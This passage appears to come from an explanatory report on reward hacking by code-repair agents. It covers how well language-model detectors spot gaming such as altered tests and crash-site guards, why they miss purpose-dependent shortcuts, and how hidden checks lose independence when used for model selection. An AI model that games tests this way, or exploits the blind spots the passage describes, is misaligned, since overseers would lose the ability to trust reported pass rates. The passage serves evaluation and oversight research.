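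Comparison helps because one agent's shortcut stands out next to another's ordinary solution. Showing the detectors five trajectories instead of one made them much better at naming the type of gaming, while going from five to ten helped less. The detectors also did better when 90% of the group was benign than when only 25% was. During training, comparison therefore works worst when most of the model's attempts already use the same trick. Including trajectories from before training might restore the contrast, but Deshpande and colleagues did not test that.

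The models were fairly good at detecting altered tests but much worse at detecting gaming that depends on the purpose of the code. They often excused a shortcut because the user in the trajectory had accepted it, the agent had openly described it, or it looked like ordinary poor engineering. A guard at the crash site could easily be mistaken for ordinary poor engineering.

Adding a second detector may not help much, because the three best models agreed on 91% of trajectories (kappa 0.81) and so probably miss many of the same cases. The examples are also synthetic, and gaming that emerges in real training may look different. For now, a detector is more useful for selecting additional trajectories for reviewers to check than for deciding which ones they can skip.

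### When a hidden check stops being independent

A team can spoil its hidden check by using it to choose a model, even if the check is never part of the reward. Suppose the team saves ten versions of the repair model during training, all with a true pass rate of 50%, and uses the hidden check to score each on 200 patches. Random variation will make the best one appear to pass about 55%. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the extra five points are due to chance.

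Choosing between versions also favours those that exploit gaps in the hidden check. If the check fails to catch a certain kind of guard, the version that writes the most such guards may score highest. The same happens if the team keeps changing the reward and retraining until the hidden score looks good. The repair model never sees the check, but the check's mistakes still affect it through the team's choices.

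The usual remedy is to divide the bugs into three sets: one for training, one for monitoring and choosing a version, and one for a single final evaluation. The final check should also use a different method where possible, such as expert review and PoC variants written after training ended. If the team changes the model because of the final result, the next evaluation needs new bugs.

Using separate bugs for training, for noticing problems early and for the final test is difficult in vulnerability repair, where usable bugs are scarce. Splitting PatchBench's 213 tasks evenly would leave 71 in each set, and a pass rate measured on 71 patches has a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points. A team could put most of the tasks in the final set, but it would then have fewer for the other two.
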